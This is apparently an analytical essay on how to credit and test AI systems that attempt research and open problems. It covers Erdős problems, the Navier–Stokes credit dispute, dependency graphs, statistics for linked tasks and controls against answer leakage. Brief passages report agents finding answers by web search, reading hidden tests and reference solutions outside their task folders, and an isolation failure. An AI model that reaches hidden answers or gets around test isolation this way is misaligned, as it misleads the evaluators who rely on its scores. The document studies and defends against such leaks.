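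Problem 728 is a stronger case. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes it as the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by an AI system with no earlier literature found. The system, Aristotle, wrote its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. Sothanaphan sensibly limits the claim about earlier literature to the date of writing, because someone may still find an older solution.

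Literature finds, rederivations and new proofs can all be useful, but only new proofs add results to the field. A literature find corrects the public record and may save someone months of work. If an agent "solves" ten listed problems through five literature finds, three rederivations and two new proofs, it has produced two new results.

The evaluator can often use the agent's logs to tell whether it found a solution in the literature, recalled it, or worked it out independently. If the agent opened a paper containing the solution, the result is a literature find. If it worked offline, the evaluator can compare its argument with the published one. Shared notation or unusual labels suggest recall, as in the solutions to Problem 2 of First Proof. A different argument is better evidence of independent work, although judges can also be wrong about novelty.

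### The Fields Medalists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Terence Tao posted the letter's full text on his blog, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*突发！陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合声明*, 2026). Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* presents the letter as a sign of growing alarm among mathematicians.

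The letter mainly argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A hard problem leads mathematicians to develop concepts and methods that often matter more than the answer. The signatories fear that the mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas."

They also object to companies measuring models by the number of open problems solved and timing the announcements to product releases, according to *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The company gets evidence of its model's ability, while mathematicians have to check, organize and explain the results. Rushed publication also leaves less time to search the literature, which creates a serious risk of misattribution and plagiarism. Tao has called good problems a non-renewable resource. When a model saturates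 an ordinary benchmark, the benchmark's builder can write new questions, but a field may need years to discover which questions are worth asking.

Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields Medalist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from working on a problem even if they don't solve it. But he declined to sign because some mathematicians pursue understanding mainly in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell them that their priorities are wrong. His argument defends problem-solving as an aim but doesn't address the complaint about companies using open problems as benchmarks. Gowers has had free and early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company.

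Li and colleagues argue more directly for such tests. The experts' literature doesn't contain solutions to open problems, so a full solution shows something that a test with known answers can't. Solutions are still fairly easy to check if the test's builder chooses the problems well. This answers the worry about measurement, but experts still have to do the checking, and they still need to confirm the claimed solutions among the 574 attempts that *OpenProblemBench* produced.

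Much of the objection doesn't apply to problems that are solved but unpublished. The First Proof contributors had already learned what they could from their problems, and the organizers recruited the referees before running the systems. Chandra and colleagues kept important open problems out of their set and advised physicists to publish results on those problems directly. A builder who needs unsolved problems could adopt part of this approach by asking the people working on a problem before including it, paying for expert checking in advance, and announcing nothing until the literature search is complete.

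## Tracing and controlling dependencies

A system that solves an open problem still draws on earlier theorems, other people's data and the judgment of whoever picked the problem. A tester needs to know which of these the system received before crediting it with the result. Tasks built from solved problems raise the same question, but the builder can answer most of it in advance by mapping the dependencies.

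### Drawing a dependency graph

A dependency graph has a node for each result and an arrow from each result to every later one that needs it. In the river example, arrows run from A to B, B to C, and so on to E. Data sets and tools get nodes too, because results can depend on them, as D does on satellite rain maps.

Citations suggest possible dependencies between results, as in the *RSI-Atlas* chains, but authors also cite work they don't need. The builder can check a dependency by removing the earlier result and rerunning the later one. If D forecasts rivers without gauges just as well without C's method for filling in missing data from broken gauges, C isn't a prerequisite for D.

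Sometimes the later result depends on an earlier one only for an observation. Adding dam releases would probably improve A's forecast as well as D's, but E's author needed D to see the errors below dams. If a builder supplies D's program and data, the system still has to find those errors, but also supplying a map of them does part of E's work.

For each arrow, the builder decides whether to supply the earlier result, withhold it or have the system produce it, and records what the human solver had. For the task based on E, the record might look like this:

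| Input | What E's author had | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| D's forecast | The program and a year of daily errors | The program and the data to compute the errors |
| Satellite rain maps | A public archive | The same archive, ending in 2022 |
| Dam releases | A table that a colleague had cleaned | Raw records, among raw records of many other things |
| Advice | A conversation with a dam engineer | None |

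The last two columns will rarely match exactly. Zhao and colleagues describe their speedrun tasks without hints as giving agents the starting point that people had when they set each record. The starting program is the same, but the people could also search the literature as they worked, while an agent without hints has to rely on what its model learned in training.

### Three ways to run a chain

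Suppose a field advanced in five steps, each of which depends on the one before. A system has a 60% chance of making each step when it starts from the correct previous result, and the steps succeed or fail independently.

The builder can supply all the prerequisites and run each step as a separate task. The system then makes three of the five steps on average. Alternatively, the builder can supply only the first result and have the system build on its own output. If a failed step ends the run, the expected number of successes is

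0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴ + 0.6⁵ = 1.38

and the last term is the chance of finishing, 7.8%. The builder can also keep the system in one continuous session but reset it to the true result after each step, whether or not it succeeded.

| | All prerequisites supplied | System's own output | Reset after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes out of five | 3 | 1.38 | 3 |
| Runs with no success | 1% | 40% | 1% |
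| Runs with five successes | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Attempts at the last step in 100 runs | 100 | 13 | 100 |

Supplying the prerequisites lets a tester learn about the later steps with the fewest runs. To see 20 attempts at the fifth step, the tester needs 20 runs if the prerequisites are supplied, but about 154 if the AI must complete the earlier steps unaided.

The unaided chain is the right test for a claim about sustained progress, although real runs are more complicated than the calculation. A system can continue from a partial success, as o3-mini did in the speedrun, or find a different route that skips a step. The tester should therefore compare the final forecast with E's, not just check the intermediate steps against B, C and D.

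With resets, one set of runs can estimate both the single-step rate and the unaided result. The tester estimates the unaided result by counting the successes before the first failure, which average 1.38 under the table's assumptions. This estimate will be too high if a system's own successful output is harder to build on than the published version. After three corrections, the system has also learned something about what this field's advances tend to look like. A tester can check for this learning by also running the later steps in fresh sessions.

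Little evidence exists on how much the choice matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues compare seven machine-learning benchmarks, of which only their own measures a cumulative series of results.

The graph also shows which failures should block later work. If the fifth step, the ice correction F, needs only A, a system that fails at B can still reach F, and the expected number of successes in an unaided run rises from 1.38 to 1.91. A builder who ran the papers in publication order would have ended many runs unnecessarily.

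### When the prerequisites give the answer away

A system needs records of dam releases to attempt E. If those records are the only new file the builder adds, the system can identify the source of the remaining error with little thought. Supplying only the results that led to E gives a similar hint, because it leaves out the dead ends that hydrologists had to consider in 2022. The builder can reduce both hints by supplying what the field had at the time, including data on soil, wind and irrigation that proved unhelpful.

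A published paper's reference list is a ready-made set of prerequisites. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recover a paper's idea from that list alone. The test used 643 papers: 120 from the machine-learning conference ICML and the rest from Nature journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. For each paper, a model read the titles and abstracts of the cited works and proposed five hypotheses. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis had the same core idea as the paper's title and abstract. The match rate is the share of hypotheses they accepted.

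To keep the paper itself out of the prompt, Chen and colleagues excluded undated references and any that weren't published before the paper, and replaced the bibliographic details with labels such as "ref-001". The models couldn't search the web while proposing hypotheses, and no model judged its own.

The seven models' match rates ranged from 3.4% to 15.0% across the six fields. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 13.3%. A pipeline in which four models reviewed one another's hypotheses and voted on them reached 36.0%. But the pipeline produced at least one match for 57.1% of papers, compared with 55.1% for the best single model in each field. The pipeline mostly produced more matching hypotheses for papers that already had one.

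If a model can recover some version of a paper's idea from its reference list alone, and does so for more than half of the papers, it is either very good at research or getting a lot of help from the list. Researchers choose a paper's references knowing what the paper will say. If paper E cites paper D, two papers on reservoir management, and one on release schedules, a reader will propose dams. The pipeline's voting instructions are to choose the hypothesis that better fits "the latent research idea implied by that bibliography". Finding that idea takes a good understanding of the literature, but a researcher starting a new project has no such bibliography to read.

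Training exposure may have helped too. In one match, Kimi K3 proposed training language models on random data to measure how many bits they can memorize per parameter. The paper with this idea had been public since 2025, and Chen and colleagues estimate Kimi K3's training cutoff as March 2026. They therefore also report results for the 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, the latest stated or estimated cutoff among the models. The pipeline's match rate on these papers was 31.1%, and the best single model's was 12.4%.

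This makes it unlikely that recall explains most of the matches, but the split may be too early. *FinCutBench* measured the boundary for GPT-5.6-Sol as June, and Chen and colleagues used the Pro version of that model. A later split would not remove the hint either, because the newer papers also have reference lists.

The date filter on references also has a gap, because it uses a paper's publication date instead of its preprint date. Authors often add references during peer review, and some of these could describe work that followed from the preprint. Of the 138 physics papers, 68 first became public before 2026, although Chen and colleagues took the list from the journal's website in July 2026.

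A test builder could measure the hint by asking a specialist who hasn't seen the paper to compile a second reading list of the same length, using only literature from before the paper became public. If a model's match rate dropped from 13% to 4% with the specialist's list, most of the original score would have come from the authors' selection. The controls Chen and colleagues plan cover the number of candidate hypotheses, their length and the reliability of the judges, so they wouldn't measure the hint.

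*ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) avoids the hint by starting from a broad topic, such as AI agents, and collecting the literature on it up to 1 January 2026. The system proposes hypotheses, and a judge checks whether later papers took the same approach to the same problem. The judge found a match for 40 of 103 hypotheses (38.8%). This figure isn't comparable with the match rates in *Reconstruction*, because any later paper can count as a match and some of the topics were very active.

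### Counting linked tasks

Choi's 103 hypotheses came from nine topics, and the success rate ranged from 2 of 12 for efficient inference to 8 of 12 for multimodal models. Hypotheses on the same topic evidently tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 103 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 30.0% to 48.5% for the overall success rate. Choi also computed the interval by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing whole topics with replacement and keeping all the hypotheses in each. This gave a wider interval of 28.2% to 50.0%.

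Research-progress tasks often have stronger links than this, because they can share code, data and prerequisites. Survey statisticians have a standard way to allow for such links. If tasks come in groups of equal size m, and the correlation between two results in the same group is ρ, then n tasks carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. The denominator is called the design effect. With 40 tasks in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective number of tasks is about 13. At a 50% success rate, the standard error rises from 7.9 to 13.7 percentage points. If the correlation were 1, every group would succeed or fail as a whole and the 40 tasks would be worth eight.

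A tester usually doesn't know the correlation but can compute a clustered standard error from the results. For each group, the tester adds up the differences between the task scores and the overall average. The tester then squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of that sum, and divides it by the number of tasks to get the standard error.

Suppose a system solves 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 tasks in the eight groups, or 20 of 40 in total. The groups differ from the average of 2.5 by 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −2.5. The squares of these differences add up to 30, and √30/40 is again 13.7 points. This formula tends to give too small an answer with so few groups, so a common correction multiplies the result by √(8/7), which gives 14.6 points.

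Comparisons between systems can be more precise. Suppose a second system solves 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0 and 0 of the tasks in the same eight groups, or 24 in total. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give the 10-point difference a standard error of about 20 points, so it would look like noise. But both systems did well or badly on the same groups. Applying the formula to the difference in each group gives a standard error of 3.5 points, before the correction for few groups. Testers should therefore publish results for each task so that others can make this comparison.

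The dependency graph helps define the groups. Tasks that share a starting program, a data set or an important prerequisite belong in the same group. When an unaided run follows a single chain, the whole run is one observation. Chen and colleagues followed the same principle when they resampled whole papers and kept each paper's five hypotheses together. Repeating a task gives a better estimate for that task but doesn't increase the number of tasks in the test.

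Measurements can also depend on one another because the same organization produced them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits a record of public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. Of the 71 substantive measurements in that record, 52 came from METR's work on time horizons, which estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. All 52 used the same collection of tasks and the same way of judging results, so Costa warns that they are not independent replications. If the tasks favor a certain type of model, all 52 measurements will share the bias, and adding more from the same program won't reveal it.

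Costa summarizes the concentration by squaring each source's share of the measurements and adding the squares, which gives 0.542. The reciprocal is 1.85, so the record is about as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally represented sources, even though 16 contributed. This figure depends only on the shares and not on how strongly the errors correlate, so it isn't an effective sample size in the statistical sense. Costa chose the record for an audit and doesn't present it as a census of the field, but it's still a useful warning for anyone who builds a large set of tasks from one laboratory's papers.

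### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Other people's work can influence an AI system's results even on a famous open problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working together on closely related problems. Buckmaster has asked whether their unpublished work influenced OpenAI's system, and OpenAI denies that it did.

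Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports both accounts. According to Buckmaster, on 15 August he and Alpöge found a blowup in the Euler equations, a version of the problem without viscosity. They used a smooth outside force, an approach almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing. On 3 September, he heard through Alpöge that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, throughout the project. He asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and says he got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and isn't accusing anyone.

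OpenAI gives its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company heard rumors on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. It gave different groups of agents different official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, which is a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It initially added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out.

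The next day, OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a stronger denial, saying it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the denial.

That period includes the August breakthrough. But the mathematical physicist Peter Woit writes in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that the pair had been working on Navier–Stokes for a year, so the statement doesn't cover any earlier sessions. This gap isn't evidence that those sessions contributed anything. Using an outside force isn't strong evidence of a leak either, because the official problem includes a version with one. Agents assigned to every version would have tried it without a tip, although this doesn't explain how they found a method that worked.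 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appear to be different, but Buckmaster disputes this, according to Live Science.

Other dependencies are much clearer. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumors prompted its effort, and a rumor that someone has solved a problem makes it seem more worthwhile to spend millions of dollars of computing on it. After the Euler result, OpenAI staff chose to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, and they used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups.

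Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the agents had a published strategy to build on and people directing their effort, in addition to the problem statement. Solving the problem under those conditions is still an extraordinary result, but a tester has to state the conditions to credit it accurately.

### Records that would help settle a dispute

Woit proposes that mathematicians who use AI agents should explain how they got a result, much as experimental scientists describe their set-up. Here, he asks which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave the agents, and when. The table extends his questions to other points that the two accounts leave unclear.

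| Question | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| What did OpenAI's staff know when they started? | Dated messages about the rumors, and the first prompts |
| Did the drafts enter the training data? | The data settings on Buckmaster's account, a list of the user data in each training run, and a search of that data for distinctive passages |
| Which versions of the model did the work? | The training dates of each version, and the time when agents switched to it |
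| What published work did the agents read? | A dated copy of the cached web pages, and a log of the pages they opened |
| Where did the successful approach first appear? | The agents' messages, in order |
| What did the staff contribute? | All later prompts, including those that passed findings between groups |
| What had Buckmaster and Alpöge already done? | Dated drafts, proof files and Codex sessions |

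Training records are the hardest to reconstruct afterwards. Once a company has removed names from user data, it may not be able to look up one person's sessions, so someone would have to search for the text itself, and that search could miss a paraphrase. The model was still in training during the effort, and OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version partway through, so records for the earlier version wouldn't necessarily cover the later one.

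OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge access to all its prompts. The prompts would help establish what the staff contributed and when, but not what the model had learned in training. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how the work began. An investigator could examine private messages and drafts from both sides without either side having to publish them.

Some readers of Woit's proposal objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration, and that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most mathematics. Woit replied that he wants mathematicians to understand what the new tools can do, and isn't asking for reproducibility. The objection is reasonable if the only question is whether the theorem is true. It is much weaker when a company presents the proof as evidence of its model's ability, because checking the proof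 doesn't show what the model was given.

Disclosure by researchers won't fill the whole table either. Leiden University (2026) describes a declaration that asks mathematicians to disclose the AI tools, prompts and methods they use. Buckmaster and Alpöge could do that for their own project, but customers of a commercial model can't disclose its training data because only the developer has those records.

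Test builders can avoid some of this trouble by keeping records from the start. Anyone who contributes an unpublished problem can list which AI products have received drafts of the solution, on what dates and under what data settings. The builder can then exclude the problem when testing models from the developers of those products, or report those models' scores on it separately.

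## Keeping answers out of reach during the test

Records made before a test can help show what a model learned in training, but they can't rule out acquired contamination, in which a system finds the answer in a search result or a file while it works. Even a vintage model could find paper B if it had web access.

Testers need evidence from each run that the answer stayed out of reach, because one run may open paper B while another run of the same system on the same task doesn't. Access also varies because search results change from week to week, people post solutions after a benchmark comes out, and different testers give a system different tools.

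### Answers found by searching

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) called this problem search-time contamination. *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that search agents found datasets containing the answers to about 3% of the questions on three benchmarks. The datasets were on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. One of the benchmarks was GPQA, even though its questions are search-resistant. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, the agents' accuracy on the affected questions fell.

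Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond a single site and distinguished three levels:

- *Benchmark metadata.* The search results include an address that names a benchmark or belongs to a site that often hosts test questions. The detector compares each address with a list of patterns.
- *Question context.* A page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by that of the question.
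- *Explicit answer.* A page gives both the question and the correct answer. A language model reads the page and flags it only if long parts of the question appear word for word alongside the answer.

On 160 human-labeled questions, the explicit-answer detector caught 83% of the explicit-answer cases and had no false positives, but there were at most a dozen such cases.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, a publicly available search agent, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The table's last column, calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts, excludes questions whose answers the agent found online.

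| Question set | Answers found online | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy without those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 87% | 85% |
| MMLU (medical) | 42 of 544 | 95% | 95% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 76% | 76% |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 91% | 91% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 3 of 149 | 25% | 23% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 41% | 40% |

Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, based on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the 77 questions for which no suspicious address turned up. This estimate is weak because the score on so few questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and because the list of suspicious addresses includes all of the code-sharing site GitHub and any address containing the word "test" or "question". The agent found explicit answers to only three HLE questions, so copying them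 could have added at most two points.

Questions with suspicious addresses may also differ in difficulty from those without, which would confound a comparison of the two groups. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse when such addresses appeared. Harder questions probably lead to longer searches, which are more likely to turn up a benchmark page.

The effect of an explicit answer is much clearer. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time at the step where the agent found the explicit answer, and 79% of the time one step later. The first figure is somewhat too low because Wang and colleagues counted steps with no provisional answer as wrong. Still, such a large increase in one step is hard to explain unless the agent used the answer it found.

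Finding an answer doesn't always change the score, though. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it must have been able to answer nearly all of those 60 without searching.

Research-progress tasks need a different detector. The source article for a medical question only provides context, whereas paper B is itself the answer to a task based on it. The explicit-answer detector would miss B because the paper doesn't contain the wording of a task written years later. A tester would have to search the logs for B's title, web addresses, authors and distinctive terms, and for the talks and code that came with it.

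### Dated document collections

A builder can have every system search the same fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. The collection would include only documents from before the hidden reference became public, so for the task based on B, it would end in 2019. A fixed collection also makes runs easier to repeat, and Wang and colleagues recommend one for comparing agents.

A web page from 2018 may contain edits made three years later, so the builder should use a copy saved in 2018.

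A search tool limited to curated sources can still leak answers if those sources include the one the test was drawn from. Valyu, a commercial search agent that uses curated databases, found no leaked answers on MedQA. But on questions drawn from PubMed, which it can search, Wang and colleagues give its leakage rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another. A literature search tool creates the same risk for research-progress tasks unless it has a strict date limit.

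A system restricted to the collection can't follow a reference outside it, read recent software documentation or find an unexpected data set. A researcher in 2019 could do all of these and also ask a colleague. The builder can estimate how much the collection is missing by checking how many of the works B cites are in it.

### Blocked sources

If a task needs the live web, the builder can block places known to contain the answer. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) do this in both of an agent's web tools. The tool that opens pages blocks known benchmark sites and any address that contains a benchmark's name. The search tool applies the same rules to the agent's queries and the results. In the logs the researchers reviewed, some agents had found solutions that earlier agents had left online, so running a benchmark can create new leaks.

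A block list covers only the copies its builder knows about. Wang and colleagues found test answers on flashcard sites, homework services and forums. For a research paper, the equivalents are a thesis chapter, a translated summary or someone else's reimplementation. ResearchGym's list of 160 blocked addresses could miss copies like these.

Blocking also takes away ordinary resources. In *AGENT2WORLD*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had agents research the web and then write simulators. They blocked the benchmarks' pages and code, as well as the code of OpenAI Gym, a widely used library of simulated environments. This makes sense for the test, but a programmer doing the same job would naturally consult that library. Blocking all of GitHub or Hugging Face would remove much of the code and data that machine-learning researchers use every day.

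Filtering queries is especially awkward in a research task. An agent that thinks of a snow term independently should check whether anyone has tried it, and that search will find paper B. If the tool replies that the query is blocked, the agent learns that it is on the right track. Silently removing B from the results avoids this hint, but the agent may wrongly conclude that its idea is new, so the tester should not penalize it for claiming novelty.

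### Clean files

The files that the builder supplies may also contain the answer. B's method might already be in the version history of A's code, a later branch, or an installed package, and saved results and trained models can reveal it too. The builder should export a single version of the code without its history, rebuild the software with packages from the right date, and keep the scoring program and hidden reference on a different machine.

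*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents remember facts from earlier sessions. A task might require an arbitrary marker that a reviewer specified two sessions before. After the first run, an audit found that agents could read files outside their task folder, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. Singh stopped using those results as evidence and moved the agents into isolated containers that held only the files they needed.

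One baseline, which stores a word-for-word record of each earlier event, scored about 0.73 before the repair and 0.59 in an early table made after it. Later runs don't support attributing this drop to the removal of the leaked files. Singh has since replaced the early table, which used one seed, meaning one run per task. A fuller run of the original 22 tasks with three seeds, apparently in the repaired set-up, gave 48 successes in 66 attempts, or 0.727, about the same as before the repair.

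The baseline's score then fell to 0.494 in the second version of the benchmark, but the tasks had changed. In the first version, 18 of 22 tasks depended on text that the baseline stores word for word, compared with 18 of 60 in the second. In the second version, the baseline succeeded in 89% of its attempts at those 18 tasks and 33% of its attempts at the rest. When Singh later ran the same 60 tasks again, the baseline scored 0.456, so scores also move by several points between similar runs. The audit established that agents could reach the answers, but these scores can't show how much that helped them.

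Testing an agent with no memory of earlier sessions is a better way to detect this kind of leak. It can't guess an arbitrary marker, so frequent successes would suggest it had found the answer somewhere else. In the second version, such an agent passed 21 of 180 attempts. Eighteen of those passes were on six tasks that turned out not to need memory, which leaves 3 passes in 162 attempts on the other tasks. Singh also planted a marked file outside the containers as a positive control and confirmed that neither the agents nor the AI process that maintains their memory could reach it.

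Research-progress tasks have no exact equivalent of the memoryless agent, because a capable system might discover the snow term on its own, but the planted file works for any task. Removing the version history also has a drawback, since researchers read old changes and discussions to learn what others tried and why it failed. The builder can restore some of that information by including the discussions up to the task's date.

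### Network isolation

Cutting the network connection is the strictest of these controls, but many models run on their developers' servers, so the agent still needs a connection to them. For this reason, Singh kept an ordinary network connection in the containers and instructed agents in the prompt to use it only to reach the model. A relay that passes only calls to the model would be safer. The tester also has to turn off any web search that the developer runs on its own servers.

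Without a network, the agent can't search the literature, download data, install software or look up an error message. It has to rely on what the model learned in training, as many of the offline agents in TheoPhysEval did when they needed published formulas. Network isolation therefore reduces run-time contamination but gives an advantage to models that have memorized more of the literature. Storing a dated document collection on the same machine would avoid much of this problem.

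Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation.

### Reviewing the logs

Log review can catch what the other controls miss. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests recording tool use and file access from outside the agent's environment, which makes the record harder for the agent to alter. It also suggests labeling outside information and tracking where it goes as the agent works. The paper acknowledges that this is demanding and can't remove the problem entirely.

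Pang and colleagues review each run in two steps. A pattern search flags queries and page requests aimed at benchmark sites. A language model then checks whether the returned page closely matches the question, and the run counts as leaked only if both checks flag it. Requiring both prevents many false alarms, but it will miss an answer on a site that the patterns don't cover. Some commercial agents can't be reviewed this way because their developers release only a summary and a list of visited pages.

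Reviewers also need rules for what counts as a violation. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an automated judge a scale from 0 (no leakage) to 3 (leakage with a real impact). On this scale, an unintended web search is a minor violation even if it finds nothing useful, and an answer in the prompt can be a violation even if the model ignores it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) treats reading a file or searching the web as neutral until the reviewer has checked what the benchmark allows. It records separately whether a shortcut existed, what the agent did with it, and whether the score is misleading as a result.

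The second approach, log review, suits research tasks better because searching is a normal part of research. It doesn't restrict an agent unless the rules penalize ordinary reading. The builder should therefore write down before the test which sources are allowed and how opening any other source affects the score.

### Testing whether the answer was used

Even when a log records that an agent opened a page with the answer, the agent may have been able to answer without it, as Gemini usually was. Rerunning the task with the page blocked helps, but the block may also change the agent's search path. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) avoids this problem with AcquaBench, which keeps the page and changes the answer on it.

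Each model attempts each question under three conditions. In the first, it has only the information that the benchmark allows. In the second, Luo and Peng add a sentence with the correct answer to one of the documents the model can find. In the third, they add the same sentence to that document, but with an incorrect answer of the same type and similar length. The main experiment used 135 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model attempted every question through four interfaces, including document search and stored memory.

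| Model | Nothing added | Correct answer added | Incorrect answer added | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The model has the same chance to see the added sentence in the second and third conditions. If it ignored the sentence, or if an extra sentence only made it search more carefully, the two scores should be about equal. They differ by 19 to 26 points, so the models' answers must have depended on the value in the sentence. In one example, a model that couldn't name the screenwriter of Alain Resnais's second film gave the right name when the document contained it, and a wrong name when Luo and Peng substituted that name.

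The last column combines the effects of the correct and incorrect answers, which for Llama were a gain of 18.0 points and a loss of 8.0. To measure how much a leak inflated the score, a tester should therefore compare the first two conditions, and use the third to check that the increase came from the answer itself.

Leaked answers can also hide a better model's advantage. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points with nothing added, but trailed by 0.6 when both could find the answer. The 0.6-point difference is too small to show that the order reversed.

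Another experiment split the answer between two documents. In one, a film was dedicated to someone identified only by a code, and the other linked the code to the name Sam Phillips. Both models tested still scored higher with the correct name than with an incorrect one, by 11.8 and 14.6 points. A detector that looks for a single document covering both the question and the answer had worked very well in the main experiment but failed here. Log reviewers could similarly miss an agent that learns from a conference program that B concerns snow and takes the equation from an unlabeled code file.

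AcquaBench uses short factual questions and fairly small models, so its percentages may not apply to research, but its method could still work for research-progress tasks. For B, a tester could plant an abstract that reports success with a snow term in some runs, and an otherwise identical abstract that credits soil moisture in others. The tester would record which method the agent tries first and its final forecast error. An agent that runs its own experiments might discard the soil term and then find the snow term, so its final scores could be similar under both conditions even if the correct abstract saved it days of work.

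## Measuring how much of a score comes from training exposure

A tester can block or alter a web page during a run, but can't remove a paper from a finished model's training data. The tester can only estimate how much the exposure raised the score, either by comparing scores on older and newer tasks or by probing the model for memorized material.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

If a model solves 62% of the tasks from before its training cutoff and 40% of those from after it, the 22-point gap may come from memory or from the later tasks being harder. In the river example, a model that had read none of the papers would probably do worse on the later tasks, because the errors left to find were less obvious. If the later tasks are easier instead, a model may benefit a lot from exposure and still show no gap.

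One way to allow for this is to compare only tasks of similar difficulty, as the builders of *FIRE-Bench* did.

### Rediscovering published findings in FIRE-Bench

FIRE-Bench's 30 core tasks use findings from studies of how language models behave. A language model first breaks each paper into a tree that runs from its broad question to its individual experiments. The builders pick an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables, and give the agent the more general question one level up, along with the data and the way to measure the outcome. The agent has to design and run an experiment, then write a conclusion. In one task, the agent investigates how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The original study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or the end, and lowest when it's in the middle.

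To score a conclusion, GPT-5.2 splits both the conclusion and the paper's findings into single claims and checks which ones match. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The score, called F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent makes five claims and three of them match three of the paper's four claims, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 67. In the builders' comparison, the automated splitting agreed with a person's with an F1 of 89.

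In runs from August 2025, no agent averaged above 50. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, scored 46.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, scored 41.9. OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the smaller o4-mini. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the averages are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Results also varied widely between runs. On one task, Claude Code's three runs averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is consistent with two perfect runs and one complete failure.

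The agents did best when the experiment was straightforward and worst when it needed careful controls. One study of racial bias in GPT-3.5's medical predictions required removing every racial cue from the patient notes before adding back a single label. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero on it in every run. *FIRE-Bench* attributes the low scores to agents leaving the original cues in the notes. But in one logged run, the agent reported removing them and still found no significant difference between racial groups.

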